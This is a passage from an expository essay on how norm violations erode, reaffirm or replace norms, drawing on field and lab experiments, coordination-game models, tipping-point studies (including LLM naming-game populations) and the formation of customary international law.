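Keuschnigg and Wolbring (2015), in *Disorder, social capital, and norm violation*, repeated the littering and theft experiments in Munich with similar results, but they found the effect only where little was at stake, and it seemed stronger in neighbourhoods with close social ties. Their explanation is that people read disorder as a sign that nobody steps in, which is new information only on streets where neighbours usually do. Volker (2017) ran 84 field experiments with 12,528 people in 33 neighbourhoods and found a smaller effect than the original one.

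There is less support for the larger claim that disorder causes crime. Researchers at Northeastern University found that disorder in a neighbourhood does not cause people to break the law (Northeastern University, 2019). Lanfear, Matsueda and Beach, in *Broken Windows, Informal Social Control, and Crime*, describe a rival explanation in which streets where neighbours don't keep watch have more disorder and more crime, without one causing the other. Litter may well lead people to drop more litter without leading them to commit more serious crimes such as burglary.

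### Good examples and bad ones

Litter shows only that somebody broke a norm. In *Social proximity and the erosion of norm compliance*, Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues (2022) let people see one another's choices. Each of 842 students at the University of Pennsylvania picked a charity. In each of 20 rounds, the student and the charity started with 100 units, worth 10 dollars, and the student could give to the charity, take from it or do neither. Other participants had rated taking as the least appropriate choice, yet between 42 and 45 per cent of the students took from their charity in the first round.

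When students couldn't see what others did, the charity's average balance was 4.9 units lower in the later rounds than in the first, a difference that could easily be chance. When they could see the choices of the one or three others in their group, it was 21.9 units lower. For every unit that others took from the charity on average, a student left it about 0.24 units worse off in the next round, but other people's gifts had no detectable effect.

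In another version, students also saw whether the others had correctly answered a question about Philadelphia's baseball team. The fall was then only 7.5 units, because students followed examples of giving as well as taking. Bicchieri and colleagues think even this slight sign of similarity made students feel part of a group. They admit that they would need another test, with randomly assigned answers, to rule out an effect of the extra information itself.

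An earlier version of the paper, *Observability, Social Proximity, and the Erosion of Norm Compliance* (Bicchieri, Dimant and colleagues, 2020), traced the decline to changed beliefs about the norm. The change mainly affected students who had obeyed at first, while those who took from the start kept taking.

Belonging to a group does not seem to protect people from bad examples. In *Group identity and peer effects in rule-following*, Bicchieri, Gächter and colleagues (2025) asked 7,033 people to follow a rule that halved their bonus, after watching seven earlier participants. When all seven had obeyed, 60.2 per cent followed the rule, compared with 54.5 per cent when one had broken it. Whether the violator belonged to the observer's own group made no significant difference. This would be consistent with group membership making good examples more persuasive but leaving bad ones as harmful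 as before.

### What parents learned from a fine

People also learn from how an authority responds to violations. Gneezy and Rustichini's study of day-care fines covered ten centres for twenty weeks in 1998. After four weeks, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, then just under 3 dollars, for parents who came at least ten minutes late. The number of late parents roughly doubled in those centres, with no similar rise in the other four. The six centres dropped the fine in the seventeenth week, but lateness stayed high.

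If parents had come to see the fine as the price of extra care, they may have kept using that care for free after the centres abolished the fine. Gneezy and Rustichini also considered the possibility that parents hadn't known what a centre might do if they were often late, and learned from the fine that the worst was 10 shekels. Either way, the centres taught parents that lateness mattered less than they had thought. A much larger fine might have taught them that it mattered more.

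### How many go on obeying

Norms may survive visible violations because many people follow rules even when they would gain by breaking them. In *Why people follow rules* (Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo, 2025), participants moved a circle across a screen to a red light and then to a finishing line. They started with 20 units, worth a dollar, and lost one every second. The stated rule was to wait for green, which took 12 seconds. Nobody punished those who went early, and going early hurt no one. Even so, 70 per cent waited, or 58 per cent when the researchers first made sure that participants understood what waiting would cost.

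In a second round, some participants watched others do the task. Among those who watched nobody, about 77 per cent waited. Seeing one person break the rule in a group of two or more lowered that rate by about eight percentage points, and seeing all six people in a group of six break it lowered the rate to 55 per cent. Seeing everyone obey hardly raised it. After seeing violations, people thought it just as appropriate to follow the rule as before, but less inappropriate to break it.

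Gächter and colleagues estimate that about 23 per cent of people follow the rule whatever others do or think, while about 30 per cent follow it only if enough others obey or disapprove of violations. The first group keeps a norm from disappearing at once, but may be too small to keep it effective. The experiment also exposed participants to other people's violations only once, whereas people in the charity experiment watched each other for 19 rounds, which is closer to life in an office or a street. The data also come mostly from American online workers between 2014 and 2018, who had to give up less than a dollar.

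### Durkheim, Erikson and the punishment of offenders

The French sociologist Émile Durkheim thought that a violation could strengthen a norm. In *The Division of Labour in Society* (1893), he describes how people in a small town react to a scandal. They stop each other in the street, visit one another and share their anger, and so learn that their neighbours feel the same way. He thought that punishment serves mainly to keep this shared feeling alive in law-abiding people, rather than to reform offenders or frighten others.

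In *The Rules of Sociological Method* (1895), Durkheim argued that some crime anticipates the morality of the future. His example was Socrates, who was guilty under Athenian law but whose crime, independent thinking, prepared Athens for a morality it needed. Durkheim held that morality can change only where shared feelings are too weak to suppress every departure from it, and that this weakness makes theft possible as well as reform.

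Punishing a violation does not always strengthen the norm. Athens executed Socrates, but this made him a hero to philosophers and did not discredit free inquiry. Even if reformers and thieves both benefit from a tolerant society, the thieves do not help the reformers.

The American sociologist Kai Erikson applied Durkheim's account of punishment to seventeenth-century Massachusetts in *Wayward Puritans* (1966). He argued that a community learns where its boundaries lie by watching what happens to people who cross them. The Puritans were unsure what their colony stood for when they attacked the followers of the preacher Anne Hutchinson in the 1630s, the Quakers from 1656 and supposed witches at Salem in 1692. Erikson found in one county's court records that the number of offenders stayed fairly steady over three decades, even while the courts were prosecuting Quakers. He inferred that a community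 finds about as much deviance as it has the means to deal with.

Court records, though, show whom officials prosecuted, not how many people broke the rules. Erikson also chose his three crises knowing how they ended, and people in a young colony are probably unsure about their community in most decades.

The punishments did not reliably strengthen the norms either. Boston hanged four Quakers between 1659 and 1661, including Mary Dyer, who had returned from banishment knowing the penalty. Many colonists stopped supporting the hangings, and the king ordered them to stop. At Salem, the authorities hanged nineteen people for witchcraft, a crime nobody could have committed, so a community can unite behind a norm even if no one has broken it. Within five years, the trials had damaged the court's credibility, the colony had held a day of fasting in repentance, and twelve jurors had asked for forgiveness.

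A violation can strengthen a norm even when nobody punishes it. In experiments from 1990, the psychologist Robert Cialdini and colleagues found that people littered somewhat less in a place with one piece of litter than in a place with none. The single piece apparently reminded them of the norm while showing that nearly everyone kept it. People littered more as the amount of litter increased.

### Hidden dissent

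Open defiance can show people that they misjudged one another. In pluralistic ignorance, most members of a group privately reject a norm but believe that most of the others accept it, as in Bicchieri's example of the veil. The economist Timur Kuran, in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), uses the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting what one wants because of social pressure. A woman who praises the veil in public to avoid trouble falsifies her preference and contributes to her neighbours' pluralistic ignorance.

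Kuran thought that people weigh the rewards and penalties for what they say in public against the discomfort of hiding what they really think. He used this to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe. Citizens had hidden their discontent so well that neither their governments nor their neighbours knew how widespread it was.

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that most other women dislike the veil. If most do, the share is 70 per cent; if not, it is 20 per cent. One in a hundred of those who dislike the veil is brave enough to go without it, so either 0.7 or 0.2 per cent of women go unveiled. If the next woman she meets is unveiled, she should raise her estimate from 20 to 47 per cent. But if another 0.7 per cent of women would go unveiled for attention whatever others thought, and she can't tell them apart from the brave ones, she should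 raise it only to 28 per cent. Selfish and principled violators therefore affect norms differently. Both show that people break the norm, but observers learn little about what others think of the norm from an act they put down to selfishness.

Hidden dissent can also come to light without a violation. The economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues surveyed young married men in Saudi Arabia and found that nearly nine in ten supported women's right to work outside the home, though most underestimated how many others did. The researchers then told some of the men the true figure, and 32 per cent of that group signed their wives up for a job-matching service, compared with 23 per cent of the rest. So a survey can have some of the same effects as open defiance, if people dare to answer it honestly.

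Defiance can also show that few people privately oppose a norm. If a woman goes unveiled where most people sincerely value the veil, they will criticize her, and any secret doubters may feel more alone.

### Norms that survive being broken

Some norms, like the Italian litter rule, stay in force although many people break them. Castelfranchi thinks such a norm is probably in decline and describes how it might end. At first people obey the norm and penalise those who don't. Then many break it but still recognise it as a norm. Finally they drop litter without noticing that they are violating a norm, and children grow up seeing only the littering.

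Sometimes a new norm against obeying the old one replaces it. Castelfranchi mentions the custom of letting women go first, which some people now consider old-fashioned or even discriminatory. People may then disapprove of a man for holding a door for a woman, as they once would have for not holding it.

A norm can take a long time to decline, because people go on blaming others for what they do themselves. A man who drops a ticket may be ashamed if someone hands it back to him, or annoyed when his neighbour drops one.

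Secrecy can also protect a norm. Keuschnigg and Wolbring cite the sociologist Heinrich Popitz, who argued that violations damage a norm less when people don't know how common they are. In a 2011 experiment by Andreas Diekmann and colleagues, which supports his argument, people who learned how much others had misbehaved were more likely to misbehave themselves. Tax offices therefore have reason to be careful about announcing how many people cheat. But secrecy also protects bad norms, since a woman who doesn't know that her neighbours remove the veil at home has one less reason to remove hers.

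### Erosion, reaffirmation or reform

Suppose a driver does 70 through town in protest against the limit of 50. What follows depends largely on what other drivers already think. If most of them secretly think the limit is absurd, her protest may encourage them to say so and ask the council for a new one. If they value the limit, they will probably be angry together, and the limit may end up stronger. If they agree with it but find it a nuisance, they may drive a little faster without defending the limit or campaigning against it.

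The town's response matters too. If it fines her and people think the fine is fair, they learn that the limit still holds. If it sends her to prison for a year, they may turn against the council, as people in Massachusetts turned against the Salem court. If it does nothing, some drivers will conclude that the limit no longer applies.

A speeding driver's reasons can make a difference only if others know them. Unless she tells people why she is speeding and what limit she would accept, she may weaken the old limit without giving anyone a reason to adopt a better one.

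## How deviation replaces one norm with another

A norm can collapse without another replacing it, as when people stop caring about litter and drop whatever they like. A new norm takes over only if enough people start doing the same new thing. Game theorists have calculated how many people this takes under different assumptions, and since the 1960s experimenters have planted small groups of dissenters among ordinary participants to see how many follow them.

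### Coordination games and rare deviations

In a coordination game, people have more than one norm they could follow, and they do best if they all follow the same one. Suppose 20 traders meet every week and pair off at random, and each buys something from her partner. Under norm A, traders ought to pay in coin. Coins are heavy and attract thieves, but everyone accepts them, so a purchase is always worth 3 to the buyer. Under norm B, traders ought to pay with written credit notes. A purchase with a note is worth 4 to the buyer, but only traders who follow B accept notes. If her partner follows A, the buyer gets 0.

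A best response is the action with the highest payoff for a person, given what she expects others to do. Suppose each trader expects this week to be like the last one. If 10 of the 20 traders used notes last week, a note is worth 4 × 10/20 = 2 on average, so her best response is to bring coins.

| Traders who used notes last week | Average value of a note | Value of coin | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|
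| 0 | 0 | 3 | Coin |
| 10 | 2 | 3 | Coin |
| 14 | 2.8 | 3 | Coin |
| 15 | 3 | 3 | Either |
| 16 | 3.2 | 3 | Notes |
| 20 | 4 | 3 | Notes |

Both norms are stable. When everyone pays in coin, a trader who offers a note gets nothing for it, and when everyone uses notes, a trader who goes back to coin loses 1. All 20 traders would be better off under B, but this gives none of them a reason to go first.

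Evolutionary game theorists then add rare deviations, in which someone fails to make her best response because she is confused, curious or stubborn. Moving the market from coin to notes takes 16 deviants in the same week, after which the other four follow. Moving it back takes only 6, because the 14 people still using notes are too few to sustain that norm. If each trader independently has a 10 per cent chance of deviating in any week, 6 or more will deviate together about once in 89 weeks, and 16 or more about once in 3 trillion weeks. The market will therefore spend almost all its time using coin, the worse norm.

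A norm is stochastically stable if a population still spends a substantial share of its time following it as the rate of deviation shrinks towards zero. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, showed that continual small deviations drastically reduce the number of outcomes that can last in this way. In simple games with two norms, the one that lasts is the norm a person would choose if she thought her partner equally likely to follow either. In the market, that norm is coin, which is worth 3 when a note is worth 2. Peyton Young published a similar theory the same year.

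In these models, deviation makes norms change, consistent with the causal claim. But it moves people towards the norm that is safer to follow when others are unpredictable, and that norm may be the worse one.

A wait of three trillion weeks can't explain how any real norm changed. The wait is so long partly because every trader deals with all the others. Suppose instead that the traders use notes and have stalls in a circle, and that each deals only with her two neighbours. If two adjacent traders go back to coin, the trader beside them has one neighbour who accepts notes and one who doesn't. A note is now worth 2 to her on average, so she goes back to coin as well, and coin spreads round the circle. This takes only two deviants, whereas the mixed market needed six. Dealing locally can therefore speed up change, but here it speeds up only the return to coin, the worse norm. Notes can't spread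 in the same way, because a trader gains from using them only if both of her neighbours accept them.

### Deviating on purpose

People who break a norm in order to change it don't deviate at random. Once everyone uses notes, a trader who understands the market has no reason to go back to coin, because she would be worse off if the others followed her. If people deviate only towards norms that would make them better off, coin loses its advantage, and a market that switches to notes never switches back.

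The change still requires 16 traders to try notes in the same week. If each has a 10 per cent chance of trying them in a given week, the wait is about 3 trillion weeks, but if the chance is 50 per cent, it is about 170 weeks. So the traders' aims determine which norm prevails in the end, but whether that happens within anyone's lifetime depends on their willingness to take the risk.

In *Evolutionary bargaining with intentional idiosyncratic play*, Naidu, Hwang and Bowles (2010) applied this idea to two groups with opposed interests, such as landowners and tenants. In their example, the groups can settle on one of three contracts, and people who can't agree get nothing.

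| Contract | First group gets | Second group gets |
|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 60 |
| Y | 12 | 20 |
| Z | 36 | 1 |

If people deviate at random, the groups end up with Y in the long run. If people deviate only towards contracts that favour their own group, they end up with X, which is far less equal. To move from X to Y, 75 per cent of the first group must hold out for better terms before the second group does better by giving in, since 60/(60 + 20) = 0.75. To move back from Y to X, about 71 per cent of the second group must hold out, since 12/(12 + 5) = 0.71. Z hardly matters, because more than 95 per cent of the first group would have to hold out to reach it. X lasts because the second group, which receives 60 under it, has so much to lose that it resists for a long time. X also produces the most in total, but the first group receives little of it.

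There is good evidence that people deviate with a purpose. In an experiment by Lim and Neary, participants departed from their best response 2.25 per cent of the time when it was also the option they preferred, and 20.85 per cent of the time when it was not. But people also avoid deviations that would greatly reduce their payoff. *Conventional contracts, intentional behavior and logit choice* models both tendencies and predicts a different long-run norm, an egalitarian bargain. Of the three contracts above, Y is closest to this. The predicted norm therefore depends on fine details of how people deviate, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any one prediction.

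### Why unequal norms last

*Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions* (Hwang, Naidu and Bowles, 2024) uses purposeful deviation to explain how norms can keep women, ethnic groups or the poor at a disadvantage for centuries, even when the norms are wasteful and no formal institution supports them. A 2017 draft of the paper gives bus seating in the American South as one example. The unequal norm was that Black passengers sat at the back, while an equal norm would let all passengers sit wherever they found a place. If the two groups follow different norms, they argue over seats and the bus doesn't move.

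Suppose the unequal norm gives each poor person 1 and each rich person 4, the equal norm gives everyone 3, and a poor and a rich person who follow different norms both get nothing. With 10 people in each group, 6 of the poor must defy the unequal norm together before the rich do better by accepting the equal one. Once the equal norm is in place, 8 of the rich must defy it to bring the unequal one back. The equal norm is therefore harder to overturn and will last longer. With 40 poor people and 10 rich ones, however, it takes 23 of the poor to end the unequal norm and still only 8 of the rich to restore it. The unequal norm then lasts longer, even though each pair gets less in total under it.

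A larger group is at a disadvantage because, when people act independently, a large share of a small group is more likely to act at the same moment than the same share of a large one. For the same reason, 6 heads in 10 coin tosses are much more common than 24 in 40.

With the same payoffs, the standard model with random deviations implies that the unequal norm would end most easily if 3 of the 10 rich people followed the equal norm by mistake. Hwang and colleagues object that in history the people who stood to gain from such changes drove them.

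Their model assumes that people decide separately whether to defy the norm, though they acknowledge that in reality one person's defiance is linked to another's. Unions and boycott committees exist to get people to act together. A large group that acts together no longer depends on luck, and its size may become an advantage. The model is more convincing as an explanation of why scattered defiance so often fails than as a prediction about organised movements.

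These games also make the difference between a free rider and a reformer more exact. The fare-dodger needs others to keep paying, whereas the first trader to offer a note loses at once and gains only if enough others copy her. Fare-dodging gives other passengers a reason to stop paying but no new norm to adopt, while offering notes suggests a norm that becomes more attractive with each person who adopts it. The trader need not be acting on principle, since the landlord who wanted rent control repealed for his own profit would also have liked others to join him. For predicting whether one norm will replace another, the relevant question is whether the violator wants others to do the same.

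### How punishment keeps norms in place

In the market, a trader who offers a note loses money because the trade fails. With many other norms, violators lose because people punish them. In 1992, Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson, who study cultural evolution, showed that punishment can stabilise almost any behaviour, whether or not it benefits the group. Suppose following a custom leaves each person worse off by 1 unit and benefits nobody. If the others impose a penalty of 2 units on anyone who ignores the custom, a person does better by following it. Punishing takes effort, so people might leave it to others, but they won't if the group also punishes those who fail to punish.

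A norm's survival is weak evidence that it is useful. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, gives duelling, blood feuds and the binding of girls' feet in China as examples of harmful norms that social punishment sustained. He also writes that norms typically hardly change for a long time and then give way quickly. Foot binding, for example, lasted for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation.

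The political scientist Gerry Mackie has explained how reformers ended foot-binding so fast. A family that left its daughter's feet unbound risked leaving her without a husband. The reformers founded associations whose members promised not to bind their daughters' feet and not to let their sons marry women with bound feet. This was like getting 16 traders in the market to switch together, so that nobody had to switch alone.

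Young thinks that a prominent person, such as a village elder or a religious leader, can also sometimes move a small community to a new norm by setting a public example. But such people risk their reputations if nobody follows, so those best able to change a norm may be among the least willing to try. He suggests that duelling lasted so long partly because it was entrenched in the upper classes.

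### Thresholds

People differ in how many others must break a norm before they will break it too. In 1978, the sociologist Mark Granovetter modeled these differences by imagining 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before she joins in. One person has a threshold of 0, another of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. The two of them bring in the person with threshold 2, and this continues until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead, nobody joins the first rioter.

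The two crowds are almost identical, so their behaviour is poor evidence of how most of their members feel. Likewise, a norm may survive because one person who would have prompted others to break it is missing, even when nearly everyone would have joined in. This can happen without the hidden dissent that Kuran described. Granovetter's model also does not distinguish between motives, so a looter and a protester each count as one more person in the street. If onlookers discount violators who are obviously selfish, those violators should attract fewer followers, but the model does not include this effect.

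The psychologist Michele Gelfand calls a society tight if it has strong norms and tolerates little deviation, and loose if its norms are weaker and it tolerates more. In 2017 she and the computer scientists Soham De and Dana Nau simulated populations that differed in how much people lost by failing to coordinate, and took a stronger need for coordination to correspond to tightness. When a change in conditions made a different norm better, the populations with a strong need for coordination responded more slowly, and their members evolved to try new behaviour less often. This fits the market example, where traders keep using coin because they fear ending up with a worthless note. But the result comes from simulated agents, and tight countries differ from loose ones in many other ways.

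All these models assume that people agree on what kind of situation they are in. In Bicchieri's theory, people first match a situation to a schema, a mental picture of how things of that sort usually go, and the schema brings a rule to mind. Bruner and Muldoon argue in *Revising Rules, Shifting Schemas* (2025) that her theory leaves the link between schemas and rules underdeveloped, and they offer a simple formal model of it. In the Haifa day-care centres, for example, parents may have kept the rule that one shouldn't impose on a teacher's kindness, but stopped seeing a late pickup as an imposition once it had a price. Restoring punctuality would then require changing how parents see the situation, and repeating the rule would do little good.

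### Minorities that don't give way

The French psychologist Serge Moscovici and his colleagues carried out the classic experiment on minority influence in 1969. They showed groups of six women 36 blue slides and asked each woman to name the colour aloud. Two of the six were confederates, people secretly working for the researchers. When the confederates called every slide green, the other four said "green" in 8.4 per cent of their answers. When the confederates said "green" 24 times and "blue" 12 times, the figure was 1.25 per cent. In groups without confederates, it was about 0.25 per cent.

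Moscovici concluded that a minority gains influence by being consistent. People can dismiss someone who wavers as careless, but two people who never waver make others wonder whether they have missed something themselves. Still, the confederates who called the blue slides green made up a third of each group and changed fewer than one in ten of the women's answers. The women could see that the slides were blue, and they gained nothing by agreeing with anyone.

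In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) recruited 194 people online and put them in ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the members of a group met in random pairs, looked at a picture of a face and each typed a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost some if they didn't. Nobody knew how large the group was or saw anyone's choices except their own and their partner's. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always typed a different name.

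In the five groups where confederates made up less than 25 per cent, an average of only 6 per cent of the others were using the new name at the end. In the five groups with 25 to 31 per cent, between 72 and 100 per cent were. In one pair of groups, a single extra confederate determined whether most of the others adopted the new name.

A quarter is far below the 16 in 20 needed in the market, for two reasons. The names were equally good, so the only risk in using the new one was a mismatch. The confederates also never went back to the old name, whereas the traders who deviated at random returned to coin the next week. Suppose a participant uses whichever name most of her last 12 partners used. The chance that confederates made up a majority of those 12 is about 1.4 per cent if they are 25 per cent of the group, but only about 0.07 per cent if they are 15 per cent. Each person who switches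 makes it a little more likely that the next will. With too few confederates, the converts meet so many people using the old name that they switch back, as the converts in the five unsuccessful groups did.

In Centola and colleagues' model, people with longer memories are harder to convert, but the tipping point stays well below half even if they remember more than 100 encounters. The researchers warn against treating 25 per cent as a universal tipping point.

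The confederates had no convictions about what to call a face and persisted because the researchers had told them to, so the experiment shows the effect of persistence, not of conviction. Outside a laboratory, people who persist to their own disadvantage may usually do so out of conviction, but pay can also motivate them. Centola and colleagues mention that the Chinese government has reportedly rewarded commentators for covertly joining online discussions and steering them towards national pride.

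### Groups stuck with a bad norm

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied norms that had become harmful, whereas nobody in the naming experiment was better off under one name than the other. They used no confederates, so any change had to start with the participants. They divided 1,020 students in San Diego into 54 groups, most with 20 members. In each round, the students met in random pairs and chose blue or green.

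At first, everyone earned more by choosing blue, and blue became the norm in every group the researchers charted. Over the rounds, more and more students earned more from green, until all of them did. Everybody knew this would happen. But when two students chose different colours, each paid a penalty that grew with the number of people choosing the other colour, so the first students to switch to green paid the most.

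The tipping point in their model is 0.5 − 0.5 × b/p, where b is the extra reward for choosing green and p is the largest possible penalty. With b = 4 and p = 10, it is 30 per cent. Once that share of a group has switched, a student does better by switching too, even if she thinks her choice will influence nobody. The researchers ran nine versions of the experiment with six groups in each.

| Version | Tipping point | Groups that switched to green |
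|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Larger reward for green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Smaller penalty for a mismatch | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Students set the penalty themselves | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| A poll on which colour students preferred | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Information about what people in other groups preferred | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster news of what others chose | 43% | 1 of 6 |
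| A prize for the four earliest supporters of the winning colour | 43% | 3 of 6 |

Hidden dissent can't explain why the baseline groups stayed with blue, because every member eventually wanted green and knew that the others did too. The students were waiting for one another to switch. The poll probably helped because it gave them a time when they could expect everyone to switch, much as the pledges against foot binding did. With only six groups in each version, the smaller differences, such as none against three, could be due to chance.

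When the students could set the penalty, they set it too high and raised it over time, especially after paying large penalties themselves. This kept them stuck with a norm they no longer wanted. Boyd and Richerson's model shows that punishment can keep a bad norm in place, and these students imposed the punishment without any authority telling them to.

Faster news of others' choices also helped less than one might expect. Students made fewer attempts to start a change when they could see immediately that nearly everyone else was still choosing blue. A visible violation may encourage others, but people may be discouraged when they also see how many still obey the norm.

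Most of the students who led the way would have earned more if everyone had chosen blue throughout, even in groups that did switch. They tended to like taking risks and dislike conforming. Because they lost money, they were not selfish violators. But they were not clearly principled either, since someone who enjoys standing out may not care much about the cause. People like this may do as much to bring a group to a better norm as people who do have a cause.

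Andreoni and colleagues' model correctly predicted whether the norm would change in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four versions of their experiment. It also predicted the result in every naming group that Centola and colleagues had studied. The two experiments therefore support the same general account, although Centola's was about arbitrary names and Andreoni's was about a norm that had become harmful.

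### Language models and the size of the tipping point

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) repeated the naming experiment with large language models instead of people. In most runs, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs. Each copy saw a record of its last five encounters and chose one of ten letters. The instructions offered points for matching the partner's choice but did not mention a group. With each of the four models, the whole population settled on one letter, usually within 15 rounds.

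When copies that always chose a different letter were then added, they converted the rest if they made up a large enough minority. The size needed depended on the letters. Even when single copies showed no preference between two letters, populations tended to settle on one of them, and overturning that letter took a larger minority.

*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* disputed this. Language models learn from text that includes research on naming games, so they might reproduce the known result instead of arriving at it through their encounters. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) defends the findings but acknowledges that more work is needed. The dependence on particular letters counts somewhat against the critique, since the standard theory of the game treats all names alike.

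Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, measured the tipping point for many pairs of conventions and found no typical value. In populations of one model, a committed minority of 3 per cent could replace one word with another, while the reverse change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair, the figures were 21 and 29 per cent. Some changes happened without a committed minority, and others were impossible however large the minority was. The tipping point also varied with population size until the population was fairly large, whereas Centola and colleagues' model had suggested that size makes little difference.

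Studies of human societies vary just as widely. Flint and colleagues cite estimates of 30 to 40 per cent for women in leadership positions, and as little as 0.3 per cent for some linguistic, political and social changes. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) puts the usual range for social conventions at 20 to 30 per cent, but adds that it depends on people's memory and who is connected to whom. The evidence that tipping points exist is therefore fairly strong, but there is hardly any evidence for a particular number that a campaigner could aim at. Even in the simple market, the number depends on the starting norm, since it takes 80 per cent to leave coin and 30 per cent to leave notes.

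### What pay and anonymity leave out

The experiments with human participants used money to stand in for people's reasons for following norms. The naming experiment covers few of the influences in Alger and colleagues' formula besides material gain and expectations about what others will do. Participants had no moral objection to calling a face by the new name, and no government had told them which name to use.

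Attachment to the old norm should make change harder. When Centola and colleagues gave people in their model a bias towards the established name, the minority needed to replace it was only slightly larger. But a mild bias in a model is very different from a belief that God requires the veil. A believer might not switch even if everyone else did, so the tipping point could be much higher or might not exist.

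Participants in the laboratory were anonymous, which protected them from the consequences that people elsewhere probably fear most. A student who chose green too early lost some of her earnings, but she made her choices at a computer and collected her pay in private. A woman who takes off her veil may lose her friends, her job or her safety, and her family may suffer too. Neighbours can also remember her violation for decades, whereas the student's losses ended with the session.

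Other omissions make change look harder than it is. Participants couldn't talk, explain why they preferred green or agree to switch on the same day, as real reformers do. They met at random, whereas real dissenters can seek each other out and keep a new norm going in one neighbourhood or profession before it spreads. Events can also change a norm for everyone at once, without anyone having to break it first to show that there is an alternative. *A research agenda for the study of social norm change* gives the example of shaking hands, which suddenly became inappropriate when COVID-19 arrived.

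The experiments also had no second group of confederates working to keep the old name. The other participants would use whatever name paid best. Outside the laboratory, defenders of a norm can be as stubborn as its critics, and the police may support them.

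## Laws that changed after being broken

In Centola's experiment, a group had a new norm as soon as most of its members used the new name, but breaking a law usually changes it only by affecting what officials do. Even if every driver in the town does 70, the limit stays at 50 until the council raises it or a court strikes it down. International law is a partial exception, because the world has no legislature and states make some of their law simply by acting.

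### Custom between states

As Goodin pointed out, a state that wants to change a custom often has to break it. But a new practice becomes law only if states also believe that the law requires or allows it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. The first state to break the old rule can hardly believe that its new practice is already law, so it can only act as if it were and wait to see whether other states copy it, protest or keep quiet.

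Before the Second World War, coastal states generally controlled a narrow strip of sea, three miles wide for the United States. President Truman (1945) proclaimed that the United States regarded the natural resources of its whole continental shelf, the shallow sea floor around a continent, as its own. The American shelf covered about 750,000 square miles. Companies were already pumping oil within three miles of California, and geologists expected to find more farther out. Truman cited no existing rule that gave the country these resources. He called the claim "reasonable and just" because the shelf extends the land, deposits often run from one into the other, and work at sea needs cooperation from the shore. Ships of all nations could still sail freely in the water above.

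The United States had told eleven governments about its plan in advance, according to EBSCO. Other states soon made similar claims (Baumert, 2024, *The Continental Shelf Beyond 200 Nautical Miles*). The American branch of the International Law Association (ABILA, 1950) reported that, within five years, a committee of international lawyers had concluded that customary law now recognised such claims. The committee knew of no government that had protested against the ones it cited. The jurist Hersch Lauterpacht called the result virtually "instant custom". States wrote the rule into a treaty in 1958, which the Rule of Law Education Centre treats as a sign of how far custom had already developed.

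It is debatable whether Truman broke a rule or acted where no rule existed. If the sea floor belonged to everyone, he had no right to claim it, but if it belonged to no one, he was only the first to claim it on this scale. The American government had been more cautious in 1918, when the State Department refused to license a man who wanted to build a platform in the Gulf of Mexico and suggested that he go ahead at his own risk if no foreign country objected.

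The claim spread quickly because every coastal state gained by copying it and shipping nations lost nothing. In 1947 Chile and Peru went further and claimed control of the sea itself out to 200 miles. The United States protested because this threatened its fishing fleet. States did not agree on a treaty until 1982, and it gave coastal countries the fish within 200 miles but kept free passage for ships. Breaking a rule can apparently change the law within a few years when other states want to do the same, but it may take decades and only partly succeed when it takes away something others are using.

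### When a violation confirms the rule

The customary ban on using force between states has survived many violations, and the International Court of Justice explained why in 1986. Nicaragua had sued the United States for supporting armed rebels and mining Nicaraguan harbours, and the United States said that it was defending Nicaragua's neighbours against attack. The court held that a custom does not need perfect obedience, as long as states generally act consistently with the rule and treat conduct against it as a breach rather than a sign of a new rule. A state that defends its conduct by appealing to an exception within the rule confirms the rule, whether or not the exception applies.

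The reason a violator gives can matter more to a custom than the violation itself. A driver who speeds and falsely tells the police that his passenger was bleeding concedes that speeding with a healthy passenger is unjustified. States that invade a neighbour and call it self-defence similarly concede that they need such a reason to invade. Truman proposed a new rule by offering a reason that any coastal state could use, whereas the United States in the 1980s appealed to a rule that everyone already accepted.

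The court's distinction is less clear when states stretch an exception. If a government calls a distant threat an "attack" and other states accept this, the ban on force keeps its wording but forbids less. The International Court of Justice allowed for something like this when it added that a state's reliance on a new exception could help change customary law if other states shared its view. Other states' reactions therefore determine whether an excuse confirms a rule or gradually weakens it.

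### Kosovo and illegal reform

In 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop its forces from killing and expelling Albanians in Kosovo. The UN Security Council had not authorised the bombing, and an independent international commission later judged it illegal but legitimate. The bombing led the philosopher Allen Buchanan to ask when a state may break international law to improve it. *Reforming the international law of humanitarian intervention* (Buchanan, 2009) describes Kosovo as the latest in a series of illegal interventions with plausible moral justifications, including India's in East Pakistan in 1971.

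Critics of breaking international law to reform it commonly object that nobody who respects the rule of law would do so, or that a state that does so forces its private moral views on everyone else. Buchanan, in *From Nuremburg to Kosovo*, finds the first objection too simple, because a person can be committed to the rule of law and still think that the present system falls far short of it. He would instead weigh several factors, requiring a stronger justification for an illegal act the closer the system already is to the rule of law and the more basic the principle the act violates. His case is easier to make for international law than for a democracy's own statutes, because there is no world legislature. But the ban on force is about as basic as any principle in international law.

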